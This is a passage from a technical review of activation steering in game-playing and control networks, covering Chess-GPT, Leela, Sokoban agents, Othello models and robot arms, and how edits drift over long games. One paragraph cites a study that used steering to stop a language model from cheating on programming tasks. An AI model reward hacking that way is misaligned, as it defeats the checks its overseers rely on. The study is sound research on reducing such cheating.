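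Random starts might also push every result towards 50% by making games depend more on chance. That can't fully explain Chess-GPT's fall from 70% to 17%, which is well below 50%. A control posted in the online discussion of the work also counts against this explanation. Stockfish at level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40. So random starts don't generally erase a stronger player's advantage. However, both players in the control searched ahead, and search depends much less on familiar patterns than Chess-GPT does. The control therefore can't show whether Chess-GPT played worse because of the unfamiliar boards or because of a low estimate of skill.

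The pattern of gains and losses favours the second reading. If random moves have already lowered the estimate, raising it should help more and lowering it further should hurt less, which matches the Elo figures in both directions. Chess-GPT's unedited score after random moves (16.7%) is also fairly close to its score from the normal start with the vector subtracted (11.9%). The smaller loss from subtraction is weaker evidence than the larger gain from addition, since a network that already plays badly makes fewer good moves for subtraction to spoil.

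Maia-2 is a useful comparison because the experimenter can change the player's rating directly while keeping the board the same. Jiao and colleagues steered it by amplifying internal features associated with a relevant chess concept, such as a threat to a piece. At ratings below 1,200, this roughly tripled the share of best moves, while amplifying random features raised it by only about 2 percentage points. At ratings from 1,800 to 1,999, amplifying the relevant features raised the share from 89.4% to 90.7%. Steering therefore helped most when the network was set to imitate weak players, with no unfamiliar boards involved.

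Maia-2's activations also contained most of the information needed to play better. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, the model found the best move 82.8% of the time at the lowest ratings. But they had selected positions that the network gets right at high ratings, which partly explains the small gain at the highest ratings.

The vector recovered only about half of the lost win rate, which supports the first reading. Karvonen's blog post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, leaves open whether a better edit could recover the rest or whether the network really struggles in games so unlike its training data. Even with the vector, the 16-layer network played about 190 Elo below the strength it had without edits from the normal starting position. The network that Mészáros and colleagues trained, which would not have benefited from estimating the players' skill, lost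 somewhat more than that in Chess960. The two networks are too different for a close comparison, but a real loss of ability of about that size is plausible. The most likely explanation is that the vector mostly corrects the skill estimate and that unfamiliar boards cause part of the remaining gap.

We can learn little about drift caused by steering from either reading, because the random moves, not the edit, had made these boards unfamiliar. The vector then pushed the network towards the moves of strong players, which probably led many games back to more familiar positions. An edit against king safety would instead push the game towards less familiar positions at every move. Subtracting the skill vector is closer to that case, since bad moves tend to produce odd boards, but the win rate combines the effects of the weak moves and the odd boards.

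### Steering Leela on puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues built a vector from one kind of position and tested it on another. They started with a measure of the network's preference for a concept:

Δc = Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)], summed over all legal moves m

Here π(m) is the probability the network gives to move m, and c is one of Stockfish 8's scores, such as the one for king safety. Suppose a quiet move raises king safety by 10 points and an attack lowers it by 40. If the network plays the quiet move 73% of the time and the attack 27% of the time, Δc = 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 40 = −3.5. Swapping the two probabilities gives Δc = −26.5.

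The gradient of Δc is the direction in which a small change in the activations raises this preference fastest. Sandmann and colleagues computed it for 10,000 positions from games between chess engines and averaged it over all the positions and all 64 squares. They then scaled the result to length 1, giving a vector v̂, and steered with

h′ = h + α × (average length of h) × v̂

The edit adds the same shift at every square of one layer. An α of −0.5 moves the activations against the concept by half their typical length. This is a large step for a method based on small changes, so the calculation alone is weak evidence that the edit will work.

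The test used 10,000 puzzles from Lichess. In some of the puzzles Leela fails, an intermediate layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. The paper calls these forgotten puzzles. The right move is often a sacrifice, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead. The best edit acted at layer 13 and made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose its strength. At a strength of α = −0.5, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. In a separate set of 8,595 forgotten puzzles, the edit recovered the right move in 71.7%.

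The edit fixed about 45% of the failures and spoiled about 1.5% of the successes, a much better result than vectors in random directions produced. This is good evidence that a vector averaged over general play can work in unusual tactical positions. It is less clear evidence that the vector works on strange boards. Sandmann and colleagues say that the forgotten puzzles "most likely never occurred in training", but that is true of nearly any middlegame position, and a puzzle with a surprising sacrifice can still have ordinary pawns and pieces.

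The edit might also help the agent solve more puzzles without having its intended effect, simply by favouring captures, checks and sacrifices regardless of what the opponent is threatening. Sandmann and colleagues checked this across 31 concepts. Concepts that were good at picking out such moves did tend to give better vectors, but the vector for the opponent's threats worked better than this tendency would predict. In a steered game, an experimenter could measure the intended effect directly by computing Δc with and without the edit in every position reached. If the difference shrank or changed sign as the game went on, the edit would be losing its intended effect, whatever happened to the win rate.

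The puzzle results don't show how the edited network would play over the next twenty moves. A puzzle's solution fixes the opponent's replies, and one wrong move usually means failure, so the network never has to play on from a position that its own odd move created. Puzzles also suit this edit because each has a clearly best move, often one that looks risky. Most ordinary positions have no such move, and caution is more often right in them. If the edit spoiled good moves in a game at the same 1.5% rate at which it spoiled solved puzzles, about 44% of games would contain at least one spoiled move within 40 moves, and the opponent would have the rest of the game to exploit it.

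Using Leela's search would change the result again, because the edit would have little left to improve. With a limit of 2,048 positions, the full engine found the first move of 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles without any edit.

### Damage beyond the target

An edit can have its intended effect and still damage the rest of the computation. When Karvonen deleted a piece from Chess-GPT's internal board, 92.0% of the 16-layer network's moves were legal on the altered board, up from 40.5% without the edit. But the remaining 8% were illegal, compared with 0.1% on the real board when nothing is edited. One cause may be that the edit also degrades how the network represents its other pieces, which would sometimes lead it to move them illegally. Deleting the c2 pawn, for example, blurred the other pawns.

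The damage also depends on the layer edited and the strength of the edit. In the 8-layer network, deletions at a single layer succeeded between 7.7% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the layer. When the strength was chosen separately for each move, the rate of legal moves reached about 98%, so much of the damage probably comes from the edit's size rather than its direction.

Othello experiments show that it can matter whether the edited board could occur in a real game. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) compares edits towards reachable boards, which can occur in a legal game, with edits towards unreachable ones. In standard Othello, where the edit changes the colour of one disc, every editing method handled both kinds about equally well. The paper also tests variants without flipping, where changing one disc's colour never gives a reachable board. When the edit instead changed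 two discs of opposite colours, one method still moved those squares towards an unreachable target, with a score of +0.65, but it scored only 0.08 for edit fidelity because it had degraded the rest of the prediction.

The contrast may arise because discs in standard Othello often change colour, so a network trained on it has to represent each square's colour in a way that is easy to update. Without flipping, a disc keeps its colour after it is placed. If this explanation is right, an edit is most likely to cause side effects when it changes something that never changes in the training games.

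A correction learned on one kind of position can also do harm on another. Jiao and colleagues retrained Maia-2's final layer on positions involving one chess concept and tested it on positions involving others. The retrained network did worse on average than the original at all but the lowest ratings. Although this was retraining rather than steering, it is a relevant warning because drift changes the mix of positions in which an edit has to work.

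### Activations that no position produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined edits that produce activations outside the range found with real inputs. They found that three common methods, including vectors made from differences between averages, produced such activations in language models. The edits could still have the intended effect on the output.

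Some of these differences are harmless. The output stays the same if the next layer's weights cancel the shift completely, or if the later layers use only the sign of an activation and the edit doesn't change it. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how other differences can be misleading. It sorts inputs into classes A and B with three ReLU units, and a positive total means A. Each class contains two kinds of input. The edit adds the average difference between the classes to a B input, and is meant to make the network classify it as A.

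| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds on both kinds of B, judged by the totals. On the first kind, it works only by activating unit 3, which is inactive for every real input. On the second kind, it works through unit 1, which real A inputs also activate.

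This hidden route can produce a wrong answer when the context changes. Grant and colleagues extended the example with a third answer, C, and a number representing the context. With unit 3 switched on, the network outputs A when the context number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. At a context number of 1, the same input without the edit still gives B, and a real A input still gives A. The edit therefore produces C, which is neither the original answer nor the intended one.

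In a steered game, some feature of drifted positions could have the same effect as the context number. An edit against king safety might pass every test on ordinary boards but, once the queens are off and the king is in the centre, produce a move that is neither aggressive nor what the unsteered network would have played. This is only a possibility because the example is artificial, but testing single positions from ordinary boards would miss it.

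One safeguard is to check whether the edit switches on units that are normally silent. Another is to move the edited activations back to the nearest point within the natural range. In the small network, this removes the edit's effect on the first kind of B, which shows that the edit worked there only by leaving that range. Some evidence also suggests that edits transfer better when they stay close to natural activations. In a simulated task, Grant and colleagues fitted edits on one group of classes and tested them on another. Edits that took the activations further from their natural distribution tended to do worse on the new group, and this distance accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy.

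For a network that reads the whole game record, matching natural activations at one point isn't enough. Mishra and colleagues prove that even if a vector is designed to make a language model's steered activations exactly match those of a real prompt at one position in the text, they will almost surely differ at the next. A small mismatch may be harmless, though.

Another approach is to steer along a curve. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found that a language model's activations for the days of the week lie around a loop. Moving the activations in a straight line from one day to another cuts across the loop, and the model's probabilities jump between days that aren't neighbours. When Wurgaft and colleagues instead followed a curve fitted to the loop, the probabilities passed through the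 days in order.

Player skill is ordered too, so Chess-GPT's activations may also follow a curve from weak to strong play, and a straight-line edit would cut across it. An experimenter could steer along the curve instead, but would have to fit it to activations from existing games. On a board unlike any in those games, the activations may be far from the curve even before the edit, and the curve would then give little guidance about which way to push them.

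## Applying the same edit once, until a goal is reached, or at every move

An experimenter who keeps the steering vector v and its strength α fixed still has to choose when to apply them. If s(t) is 1 at the edited moves and 0 at all others, the activations at move t become

h′(t) = h(t) + s(t)αv

The experimenter can apply the edit at one move, for instance to provoke a sacrifice, or repeat it until a particular event, such as castling. Applying it at every move suits a lasting trait such as playing strength.

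Editing fewer moves gives drift fewer chances to start. Let u again be the most that one changed move can worsen the result if the unsteered network plays the rest of the game. Editing k moves then worsens the result by at most ku, provided the edit has no effect once the experimenter stops applying it.

Stopping the edit doesn't itself return a game to familiar positions. Suppose 40% of games are in unfamiliar positions when the edit stops, and no game enters one afterwards. If each of those games has a 12% chance of returning to a familiar position at each move, 11% of all games are still in unfamiliar positions ten moves later. If the chance is 1%, 36% are.

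### What survives from one move to the next

When a network receives only the current board, an edit made at one move can affect later moves only by changing the board. If an edit at move 12 doesn't change the agent's choice, it has no effect at move 13.

A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a set of activations that it carries from move to move and updates with each new observation. An edit to the hidden state can affect later moves even if the board stays the same. Suppose the network keeps half of any added shift at each move. The table shows the total shift at moves 12, 13 and 14, in multiples of αv.

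| Edit applied at | Board-input network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Move 12 only | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| Moves 12 and 13 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1.5, 0.75 |
| Every move from 12 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1.5, 1.75 |

If a share λ of the shift persists from one move to the next and the edit is applied at every move, the total shift approaches 1/(1 − λ) times the original shift. That is twice the intended shift for λ = 0.5 and ten times for λ = 0.9. An edit strength that passes a test on a single position could therefore be far too high by move 30.

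Real recurrent networks don't forget at a constant rate. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and stores its planned moves in 59 of the 96 channels of its hidden state. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41.3%. An edit to a planning channel is therefore more likely to have a lasting effect than an edit to one of the other channels.

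A brief edit can also have a permanent effect by reversing a close choice. In a level with two equally good routes, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the slightly stronger plan suppress the other within two steps. If an edit changed which plan was stronger, the network might keep to the new one without further edits. In their steering test, edits to the channels for box and agent movements succeeded in 88.1% of cases, but the test checked only whether the next action changed, so it doesn't show whether the network would keep to a new plan.

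A move-history network such as Chess-GPT chooses each move using activations from earlier in the game record, which the software can either store or recompute at every move. The table shows which moves' activations contain the edit when the network chooses move 14.

| Edit applied at | Earlier activations stored | Recomputed, edit on current move only | Recomputed, edit on whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
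| Move 12 only | 12 | None | None |
| Moves 12 and 13 | 12, 13 | None | None |
| Every move from 12 | 12, 13, 14 | 14 | 1 to 14 |

The effect of stopping the edit therefore depends on the software. Software that stores earlier results keeps the earlier edits available to the network, while software that recomputes the record without the edit removes them all. The changed moves stay in the record either way. There is no difference if the edit covers the whole record from the start, as Karvonen's skill edit does.

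The layer also matters because an edit changes the stored activations used for later moves only in the layers above it. An edit after the last layer therefore changes the current move but none of the stored activations.

### Steering a Sokoban agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues give the clearest example of an edit with a stopping rule. Their Sokoban agent also has a hidden state. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. In one type of level, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. There were 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs, so they are less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

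The edit used vectors from probes that read the agent's plan for each square. It had two parts:

- At every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, to stop the agent from planning to use them.
- They added a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route, but only until the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it.

An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers repeated the edits with vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives average success rates over five probes of each kind.

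| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random | Box's route | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors did much better at every layer, but the random vectors show that just disturbing the short route can be enough. The random vectors' results for the agent's route at layer 3 had a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five random probes must have succeeded in well over half the levels. The box's route at layer 3 gives the strongest evidence that the content of the vector matters, because random vectors almost never worked there.

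The stopping rule follows from what the direction vector means. For the agent's route, the vector encodes the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square. Adding "from above" supports the long route until the agent reaches the square. Once the agent has passed, the correct value is usually "never", and adding "from above" would encode a plan to come back. The "never" vectors on the short route stay correct because the agent should avoid those squares until the level is over.

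This reasoning is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. Bush and colleagues varied the strength of the edit and the number of squares edited on the long route, but they didn't report what happens if the direction vector stays on. When they left out the "never" vectors, which were otherwise applied at every step, success fell much more for the agent's route than for the box's route. The "never" vectors were therefore important, but this doesn't show that they needed repeating, because the researchers removed them completely instead of applying them once.

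Another experiment used an edit to prevent a mistake. In 200 further levels, the agent always pushed a box into the entrance of a corridor, which blocked its way to another box. The researchers edited the plan until the agent moved the box at the entrance, then let the unedited network play the rest of the level. With suitable layers and strengths, this let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed.

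Sokoban has no opponent, its walls and targets stay fixed, and boxes move only when the agent pushes them, so the researchers could choose the squares and the stopping rule before the level began. In chess, an edit that encourages castling until the king has castled might never stop, because the opponent can force the king to move and so make castling illegal. The edit would then keep encouraging castling, with unpredictable effects on the agent's other moves. A safer rule would also end the edit when castling becomes impossible or after a fixed number of moves.

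### One vector for a whole maze

How long an edit stays useful depends partly on whether its content stays true. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) steers an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The agent has no memory and chooses each step from an image of the current maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When it is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

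The researchers computed a "cheese vector" with the agent at its starting square, by subtracting the activations without cheese from those with it. They then subtracted this same vector wherever the agent was in the maze. Across 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The vector still worked after the agent had left the starting square, presumably because the cheese hadn't moved.

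The same vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A second vector, which drew the agent towards the top-right corner, often transferred between mazes, which makes sense because the corner is in the same place in every maze. Both results come from inspecting examples rather than from a count. Like the cheese vector, a chess vector for attacking the king's usual castled position could stop being useful when the king crosses the board.

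A successful test with αv doesn't show that −αv will have the opposite effect, whether the edit is applied once, until a goal is reached, or at every move. Adding the cheese vector had no effect on the probability of going to the cheese, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make the agent avoid the corner.

Most of these tests looked at a single decision, but Mini and colleagues also measured how well an edit would guide the agent along a whole path. They set one activation in a channel that tracks the cheese to a high value, to mark a chosen square as the destination. For the direct path to that square, they calculated

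P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

where p_i is the probability of taking the correct step i. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average over all destinations was 0.647, rising to 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels they had found to track the cheese. At 0.695 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a single detour only about 3% of the time. It might still arrive after a detour, but the calculation shows how small failures at each step add up even when the edit is always on.

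### Early layers, late layers and the move number

An unchanged edit can gradually lose its effect during a game even if the positions remain familiar. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained an eight-layer network on move histories from two versions of Othello. The rules were the same, but the second version scrambled which symbol stood for which square.

The researchers found one rotation Ω, a 512 × 512 matrix, that best converts the network's activations for the first version into those for the second. They gave the network games in the first version's symbols, replaced h with Ωh at one layer, and checked whether it now predicted legal moves in the second version's symbols. They scored the predictions by

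score = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the correct distribution of next moves, Q is the network's prediction, and U gives every move the same probability. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a prediction is from the correct distribution. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random guessing. Without the rotation, the score was −2.9 because the network confidently predicted moves in the wrong symbols.

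The rotation brought the score close to its maximum at all move numbers when applied at any one of layers 1 to 7. At layer 8, it worked well for the first prediction, but its effect faded as the game went on.

Chawla and colleagues attribute this to how much computation remains after the edit. When they rotate the activations at an earlier layer, the remaining layers continue the computation in the second version's terms. After layer 8, only the conversion into move probabilities remains, so the rotation can do little more than translate the output. That is enough at the start of the game, when predicting a move is close to translating a symbol. Later, the activations contain much more information about the board, computed in the first version's terms, and one rotation after layer 8 can't correct it all.

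They also point out that the rotation was fitted to all the layers together, so it may fit layer 8 less well than the others. This could be a large part of the explanation, since the edit works at layer 7, where only one layer is left to process it. Fitting a separate rotation to layer 8 would help separate the two causes. If that rotation worked at every move number, the shared rotation's poor fit would be the main cause.

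The fading at layer 8 can't be due to drift. The moves came from existing games, and the network had trained on random legal games of the same kind, so late positions, like early ones, were of a kind it had seen in training. If an edit weakens with move number in a steered chess game, the experimenter should check whether it also weakens at the same move numbers in ordinary games before attributing the weakening to drift.

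Editing an early layer doesn't always prevent fading. In another experiment, the network had learned both standard Othello and DelFlank, a variant in which captured pieces disappear and a player can move next to any of their own pieces. Chawla and colleagues took move sequences that were legal in both games and added a fixed vector to make the network follow DelFlank's rules. At layers 2 and 3, the vector achieved about 75% of the possible improvement early in the game, but only about 30% by move 30. At layer 5, it had almost no effect.

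One possible reason is that each move in the record adds evidence against the edit. The researchers expected about 19,500 of 20 million random DelFlank games to be legal under standard rules at move 5, but only about 19 at move 10, a fall by a factor of about four per move. A long sequence that is still legal in standard Othello is therefore very unlikely to come from DelFlank. If each move multiplied the odds of standard Othello by four, a vector strong enough to cancel five moves of evidence would still leave odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favor of standard Othello after ten moves. The measured decline was much more gradual, so the network can't be updating on the evidence this strongly, but the effect may still contribute.

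In a real steered game, the record could start to support the edit instead. If the vector made the network play a move that is legal only in DelFlank, the record would rule out standard Othello, and the edit might no longer be needed. A test with a different variant offers some support for this. After a move that was legal only in standard Othello, the probability the network assigned to the other game dropped towards zero, most reliably in layers 5 and 6. The response weakened in longer sequences, so a decisive move may have less influence late in a game. Strong moves in a Chess-GPT game could similarly reinforce an edit that raises the model's estimate of the players' skill.

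### Edits inside a tree search

When an agent uses tree search, an edit applied "at every move" also applies to moves that the agent explores but doesn't play. Leela's search uses the policy to choose which moves to explore and the value output to evaluate the resulting positions, then plays the move it has explored most. If the search evaluates 800 positions per move, an edit that is always on affects up to 32,000 evaluations in a 40-move game, nearly all of them for positions that never occur in the game.

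About half of the positions in the search tree have the opponent to move. If the edit makes the network give less weight to the safety of the king of the side to move, it will do so for both players, and the search will explore lines in which the opponent also neglects its king. The agent might then choose an attack that works only if the opponent defends badly. To avoid this, an experimenter could change the schedule within the tree, applying the edit only at positions where the agent is to move or only at the position actually on the board.

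Whether the search limits drift depends on which outputs the edit changes. In a simplified version of the usual rule, the search next explores the move with the highest

Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average predicted result, P is its probability under the policy, N is the total number of visits so far, n is the number of visits to this move, and c is a constant. Take the earlier example, in which the edit raised the attacking move's probability from 27% to 73%. Suppose the attack has a predicted result of 0.3 and the quiet move 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and set c to Leela's default of 1.745. The attack gets more visits at first, but the quiet move overtakes it after about 60 visits in total. A longer search would therefore reject the edited policy's choice.

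This correction could fail in two ways. If the moves have the same predicted result, the visits follow the policy's probabilities, so the edit decides the move however long the search runs. Leela's policy and value outputs also share the same main layers, so an edit there could raise the attack's predicted result too. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.6, more search would favour the attack even more. A search with an unedited value output would probably block edits that lose material but allow changes of style that look harmless. The game could still drift into unfamiliar positions if the value output rated them as equally good.

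Sandmann and colleagues ran the closest existing test, although they altered the policy instead of using a steering vector. They took the policy from the second-to-last layer, left the value output unchanged, and used this network throughout the search. They compared it with the normal network on puzzles the normal policy solves and on forgotten puzzles like those in their steering test. The table shows how often the engine played the first move of the solution.

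| Positions searched | Forgotten, normal | Forgotten, altered | Solved, normal | Solved, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 99.99% |

The altered policy made a large difference in both sets when the search examined a single position, but almost none of that difference remained at 2,048 positions, whether the change had helped or harmed. Puzzles are the easiest case for a search to correct, though, and more of the change would probably remain in ordinary positions with several good moves. The test also scored only one move per puzzle, so it couldn't measure drift.

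No published study appears to have run a steering vector inside a tree search over full games. Anyone who does will need to control what the engine carries over between moves. Chess engines commonly keep part of the search tree after each move and store the network's evaluations for reuse. If the experimenter edits the network only at move 12, some evaluations from the edited network can still influence move 13, even though the network has no memory. Clearing the tree and the stored evaluations between moves would prevent this.

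## Changing the strength or recomputing the edit at each move

As a steered game goes on, a fixed edit αv can become too strong or too weak, or point in the wrong direction. An experimenter can change the strength α from move to move or compute a new direction for each position. Most of these methods rely on information about the current position, which may be less reliable once the game has drifted.

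### Strength set by the move number

The simplest rule looks only at the move number. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, looked for such a rule in a 12-layer move-history chess network. At each point in 500 human games, they found the piece the network was most likely to move and used a probe's vector to delete it from the network's internal board. Their edit was

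h′ = h + η × ‖LayerNorm(h)‖ × v̂

where v̂ is the vector scaled to length 1, η is the strength, and LayerNorm is a standard step that rescales activations to a similar length. They tried values of η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05, and measured how much probability the network then gave to moves that would be legal without the piece. At move x, the middle of the range of strengths that worked was about

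H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best strength | 0.558 | 0.395 | 0.335 | 0.313 | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.300 |

After move 5 the curve falls by only 0.005 more, a tenth of the gap between the tested strengths. So for most of the game the formula amounts to a constant strength of 0.3, which succeeded about 92% of the time after the first move.

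The width of the range probably matters more for drift. Davis and Sukthankar found that the range narrows as the game goes on. Suppose any strength within 0.2 of the best one works at move 3, but only strengths within 0.05 work at move 25. If the best strength were 0.1 higher in steered games than in ordinary ones, a constant 0.3 would still work at move 3 but fail at move 25.

They suggest that the best strength falls because each new move adds proportionally less to the activations, and that the range narrows because later positions contain finer detail for a large edit to overwrite. Both explanations are conjectures. The curve also comes from ordinary games rather than steered play, and covers only deleting a piece in the first 25 moves. It gives the same strength at move 25 whether the king has castled or has moved into the centre.

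In robot control, the best steering strength can differ greatly between kinds of task. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers a network along the directions in which further training had shifted its activations. On one set of tasks, a strength of 0.5 raised the success rate from 82.8% to 88.2%, but a strength of 2.0 lowered it to 73.2%. On another set, 2.0 was the best strength tested, raising the success rate from 95.4% to 98.8%. If the best strength varies this much between kinds of chess position, the move number alone is a poor guide to it.

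### Strength set by a target readout

Another rule chooses the strength that brings a probe's score to a target. Karvonen tried this when deleting pieces from Chess-GPT's internal board. Let A be the current activations, P the probe's weights for the piece, V the vector to subtract, and t the target. The strength is

s = (A·P − t) / (V·P)

because the score after the edit is then A·P − s(V·P) = t. With V·P = 8 and a target of −10, which is the one Karvonen used, a piece that scores 6 needs a strength of 16/8 = 2. A piece that scores 2 needs 12/8 = 1.5.

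This worked, but it was consistently about 1 to 2 percentage points worse than a single fixed strength. This may be because reaching the same probe score can take more change than the later layers need in some positions and less in others.

Karvonen also searched a range of strengths in each case for one that gave legal moves, and reached a success rate of about 98%. This is an upper bound, since the search had to know which moves were legal on the altered board. Some of that success may also be luck, because the network's moves were drawn at random from its probabilities. If every attempt had an independent 92% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 1 − 0.08² ≈ 99% of the time, without any better choice of strength. Attempts on the same position aren't independent, but the 98% probably overstates what a practical rule could achieve.

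A target rule can also make the wrong correction if the probe scores a drifted position inaccurately. In the two-activation network, the probe's score is 2h₁ + h₂ − 3.5, while the choice of move depends only on h₁. Suppose the experimenter wants the score to be −2.5, the average for an exposed king. Adding αv changes the score by 5α, so the rule sets α = (−2.5 − score)/5. Now suppose drift changes h₂ but not h₁.

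| Activations | Score before | α | Score after | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), ordinary position | 2.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 88% |
| (2, −1), after drift | −0.5 | −0.4 | −2.5 | 69% |
| (2, 5), after drift | 5.5 | −1.6 | −2.5 | 96% |

A fixed α of −1 would have given an 88% chance of attack in all three cases. The rule needlessly weakens the edit in one drifted position and strengthens it in the other. The final score is exactly on target each time, so the readout doesn't show the problem.

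### Editing less often, or limiting the change in moves

A rule can also leave most positions alone. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, steered a language model to stop it from cheating on programming tasks, which could take up to 120 turns. If v has length 1 and p = v·h measures how far the activations extend along it, their cap is

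h′ = h − max(0, p − τ)v

A cap with a threshold τ of 2 cuts a p of 5 to 2 and leaves a p of 1 unchanged. The paper also uses a floor, which raises p to a threshold when p is below it. The cap reduced cheating and disturbed the activations less than adding a vector at every step. In a game, it would probably change fewer moves. But if drift raised p for reasons unrelated to the concept, the cap could start editing almost every move.

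Poupart and colleagues set the strength by its effect on the network's choices, which avoids the need for a concept readout. They choose a budget β for the change in the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and use the approximation

α = √(2β / c)

where c measures how sharply those probabilities respond to a small step along the vector. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the strength is 1. They calculate one strength from the data used to fit the vector, but an experimenter could recalculate c at each move. If c rose to 0.8 in a drifted position, the strength would fall to 0.5.

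This kind of budget also limits how fast steered and unsteered games can separate. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between their move probabilities is at most √(β/2). A budget of 0.1 allows a distance of up to 0.22 at every move, which is enough for most games to separate within a few moves. Guaranteeing a distance of at most 0.02 would require a budget of 0.0008 and, for the same c, a strength about 11 times smaller, at which the edit might have little visible effect. The budget also can't ensure that the changed moves serve the experimenter's purpose, because it limits only how much the probabilities change.

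Poupart and colleagues tested steering with a fixed vector and strength in full matches of simulated football. Steering one team towards passing raised its completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, with a measured divergence of 0.12 against a budget of about 0.1. Vectors fitted in matches against one opponent also increased passing against others. So a fixed edit can keep working through a whole match. But the results varied a lot between matches, and pass counts don't measure how unfamiliar the play became.

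### Feedback control in robots

A feedback controller measures the result of its last action and adjusts the next one. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to a robot arm in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their system, CTRL-STEER, steers the arm by overwriting the activations of ten units associated with motion. Fixed steering sets all ten units to the same constant at every step, whereas CTRL-STEER keeps adjusting the values to make the arm move higher or faster.

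One version uses a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, a standard tool in engineering. With e(t) as the target height or speed minus the current one, it sets the activations to

α(t) = K_P e(t) + K_I [e(0) + … + e(t)] + K_D [e(t) − e(t−1)]

The first term responds to the current error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), which applies PID control to activation steering more generally, explains that this term alone can leave a constant error. The second term removes that error by adding up past errors, and the third reduces overshoot by responding to how the error is changing. Babu and colleagues use K_P = 4, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 1. If the error is 1.0 now, was 1.2 at the previous step and totals 6 so far, then α = 4 + 3 − 0.2 = 6.8. They keep α between 0 and 20 because stronger edits interfered with the task.

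The other version is a small policy that learns by trial and error to set each of the ten values separately. Babu and colleagues train one for each task, starting from the PID controller's output and rewarding both steering and task completion. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of simulated tasks.

| Method | Success, height | Mean height (m) | Success, speed | Mean speed (cm/s) |
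|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 0.792 | 71.4% | 14.2 |
| Constant 5 | 70.8% | 0.791 | 71.6% | 14.4 |
| Constant 10 | 71.3% | 0.790 | 57.9% | 14.1 |
| Constant 20 | 27.4% | 0.756 | 1.9% | 12.3 |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.791 | 72.5% | 14.3 |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.787 | 76.1% | 14.2 |

Strong fixed steering for speed cut the robot's average success rate to about 1.8%. The PID controller and the learned controller both kept success close to the unsteered level or above it, but they barely changed the mean height or speed. The arm averaged about 14 cm/s against a target of 30 cm/s. A constant strength of 5 did about as well as the PID controller. The learned controller's extra successes may come from its reward for completing tasks and have little to do with steering.

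A second benchmark gives better evidence for feedback. On pick-and-place tasks, the learned controller raised the mean speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A constant strength of 20 raised the speed to 25.2 cm/s but cut the success rate to 14.9%. The comparison didn't include a weaker constant strength, though, so a well-chosen one might have done as well as the controller.

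### What a rival would change

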